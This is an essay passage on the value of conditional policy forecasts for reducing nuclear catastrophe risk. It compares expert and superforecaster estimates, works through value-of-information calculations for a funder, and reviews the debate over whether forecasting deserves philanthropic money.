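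Answers about events have a similar problem. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Together, these figures imply that 58% of catastrophes would happen in worlds where China had invaded. Some of those catastrophes would have other causes, but 58% is still hard to reconcile with the 10% to 15% that experts attributed to conflict between China and the United States. People may exaggerate the effect of a dramatic condition, as they perhaps did in the biosecurity surveys.

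### Which disagreements change the ranking

Experts and superforecasters disagree about the baseline by a factor of five, but this doesn't change the order of the policies, because a different baseline scales every policy's benefit by the same factor. If the superforecasters accepted the experts' 5% and changed nothing else, the network would reduce the risk by 0.06 percentage points and the reviews by 0.015, so the network's reduction would still be four times as large. The number of deaths in a catastrophe doesn't affect the order either, as long as every policy prevents the same mix of small and large wars.

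Relative reductions and chances of adoption differ between policies, so disagreements about them can change how the policies rank. The 50-fold gap over the value of failsafe reviews is the product of a fivefold disagreement about the baseline, a twofold one about the reviews' effect and a fivefold one about what $500 million could achieve. If the experts used the superforecasters' forecasts of adoption, the network would reduce risk by 0.1 points and the reviews by only 0.03. A funder choosing between them should therefore study whether governments would agree to reviews. Optimists in the survey considered reviews uncontroversial and an easy way for a state to look responsible. Pessimists thought that North Korea and Israel were unlikely to take part.

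Beliefs about how nuclear wars start could also affect how people rank the interventions. Superforecasters who thought deterrence was inherently fragile gave the network an average rank of 1.67, while those who thought it could be robust gave it 3.47. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, though it was the clearest of eight comparisons. The experts showed no such split over the network.

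The baseline does matter when a funder chooses between nuclear policy and biosecurity, or decides whether to spend anything. The objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* is strongest for these decisions.

A tenfold disagreement about a policy's value may not change whether it is worth funding. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion in damage, or about $8 million a life. At that value, every policy in the table except ending sole authority would be worth funding, even on the superforecasters' figures. A charity that could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would reject all six policies, even on the experts' figures, unless it expected far more than 10 million deaths.

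### When another forecast is worth buying

McCaslin and colleagues measured the value of a question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's beliefs. A funder should pay for an answer only if it could change what she does. Suppose she accepts the experts' medians but is unsure whether the baseline is 5% or 1%. If she has already decided to fund either the network or the reviews, learning the true baseline is worth nothing, because it wouldn't change her choice.

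Suppose instead that she thinks her money is equally likely to raise the chance of reviews by 15 points or by three. At a 5% baseline, the reviews would cut the risk by 0.15 points in the first case and 0.03 in the second, or 0.09 on average. The network would cut it by 0.125 points, so she would fund the network. If she could first learn which case was true, she would switch to the reviews half the time and gain 0.025 points when she did. The average gain is 0.0125 points, or 1,250 lives. At the network's price of $40,000 a life, she should pay up to $50 million to find out for certain.

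Knowing the baseline becomes valuable if her alternative is a different cause. Say she could spend the $500 million elsewhere and save 5,000 lives at $100,000 each. The network would save 12,500 lives if the baseline is 5% and 2,500 if it is 1%. If she thinks these equally likely, the network saves 7,500 on average and she should fund it. If she knew the baseline, she could switch to the other cause when it is 1% and save 2,500 more lives, which averages to 1,250 over the two possibilities. At $100,000 a life, that is worth $125 million.

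No forecast provides certainty, so these are upper limits. Chances of adoption are easier to investigate than baselines. A funder could interview officials in each nuclear-armed state, or pay for a small campaign and see which governments agree to talk.

Forecasts cost little compared with a grant of this size. Williams and colleagues paid participants an average of $525 before prizes, or about $78,000 for the 148 who finished both surveys, plus staff costs. If the study gave the funder even 1% of the $50 million benefit, it would be worth several times those payments. The same study would not be worth running before a grant of $50,000. It would also be poor value if the results arrived after the decision, or if the funder had already made up her mind.

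AI may make smaller purchases worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. A funder could ask them about dozens of versions of a policy and many levels of funding, though the accuracy of the answers is unproven.

### Use by governments and funders

Decision-makers also need forecasts in a form they can use. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% if the United States went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. When they gave this conditional forecast to President Kennedy, who was considering the invasion, they left out the number and told him it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

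*The Swift Centre AI Policy Challenge*, a 2026 competition run by a British forecasting organisation, tried to put numbers into official advice. Entrants chose one of five professional forecasts about AI and developed up to three options for a UK Secretary of State. The organisers provided a short template like the ones officials use. They received 29 submissions, on subjects including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and outbreaks caused with the help of AI, and planned to send the best to people in government.

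This helps ministers, who rarely have time for a long study. But the forecasters had to finish before anyone wrote the options, so they could forecast only the danger, and the entrants had to estimate for themselves how each option would change it. In a second round, the forecasters could estimate the risk under each option, which would give the minister the comparison she needs.

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a similar gap in his *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He says that conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, but that fitting them to their needs remains a big challenge. For example, officials want forecasts that draw on secret documents, which a public panel cannot see. They also need reasoning along with the forecasts. Rosenberg thinks forecasts work best beside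 detailed research, such as Righetti's model of bioterrorism, but says that most topics lack such research.

Rosenberg says that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on how to handle increasingly capable models, and that the institute has advised senior US national security officials. He cannot publish most of the details, but he can discuss a call for proposals for better AI tests, issued by Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Participants in the 2022 tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on those scores. The funder told the institute that these findings contributed to its decision to issue the call.

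This is good evidence that forecasting research influenced a funder, but the forecasts were about technical progress, not the effect of a policy. There appears to be no public example of a government or funder changing a decision because of a forecast that compared catastrophic risk with and without a policy. The confidential cases may include examples, but outsiders can't check whether the forecasts changed a decision or merely supported one already made.

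They also can't check whether the influence was good. One reader, who considers the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI absurdly low, replied that the institute's advice may have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree. That answers the reader's complaint, but the two groups' agreement doesn't show that either is right.

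### Whether forecasting deserves the money

Rosenberg was replying to *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a trader who was for about a year the top-ranked forecaster on the website Manifold. The trader estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that this should have produced concrete results by now, as other causes have by getting hens out of cages or saving about 200,000 lives through malaria charities. The trader suspects that forecasting survives because it is enjoyable and part of the movement's culture, and thinks that donors who fund risky projects have to stop when those projects don't produce results.

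Rosenberg prefers to compare the institute with think tanks and public data sources, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it would excuse almost any research from showing results. He accepts that the public evidence is limited and says the institute has shared its case studies mainly with its funders.

The economist Eva Vivalt, who helps run a platform for forecasting social science results, suggested estimating the benefit of forecasts from the budget of each organisation that uses them, the share of spending they inform, and how much they improve that spending. She is confident that organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts, though she expects the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them.

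If forecasts informed 0.1% of that $100 billion and made the money 10% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year, and it would take ten years to recover the $100 million. If they informed 1%, it would take one year. The trader distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large number. Vivalt replied that she meant a share of a budget, which an organisation could track by recording which of its programmes use forecasts.

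The improvement is harder to measure than the share, because nobody sees what an organisation would have funded without the forecast. A randomised trial could show this by giving forecasts to only some grant committees and comparing their choices with those of the others. Vivalt knew of no such trial when she wrote, but said she was working on one.
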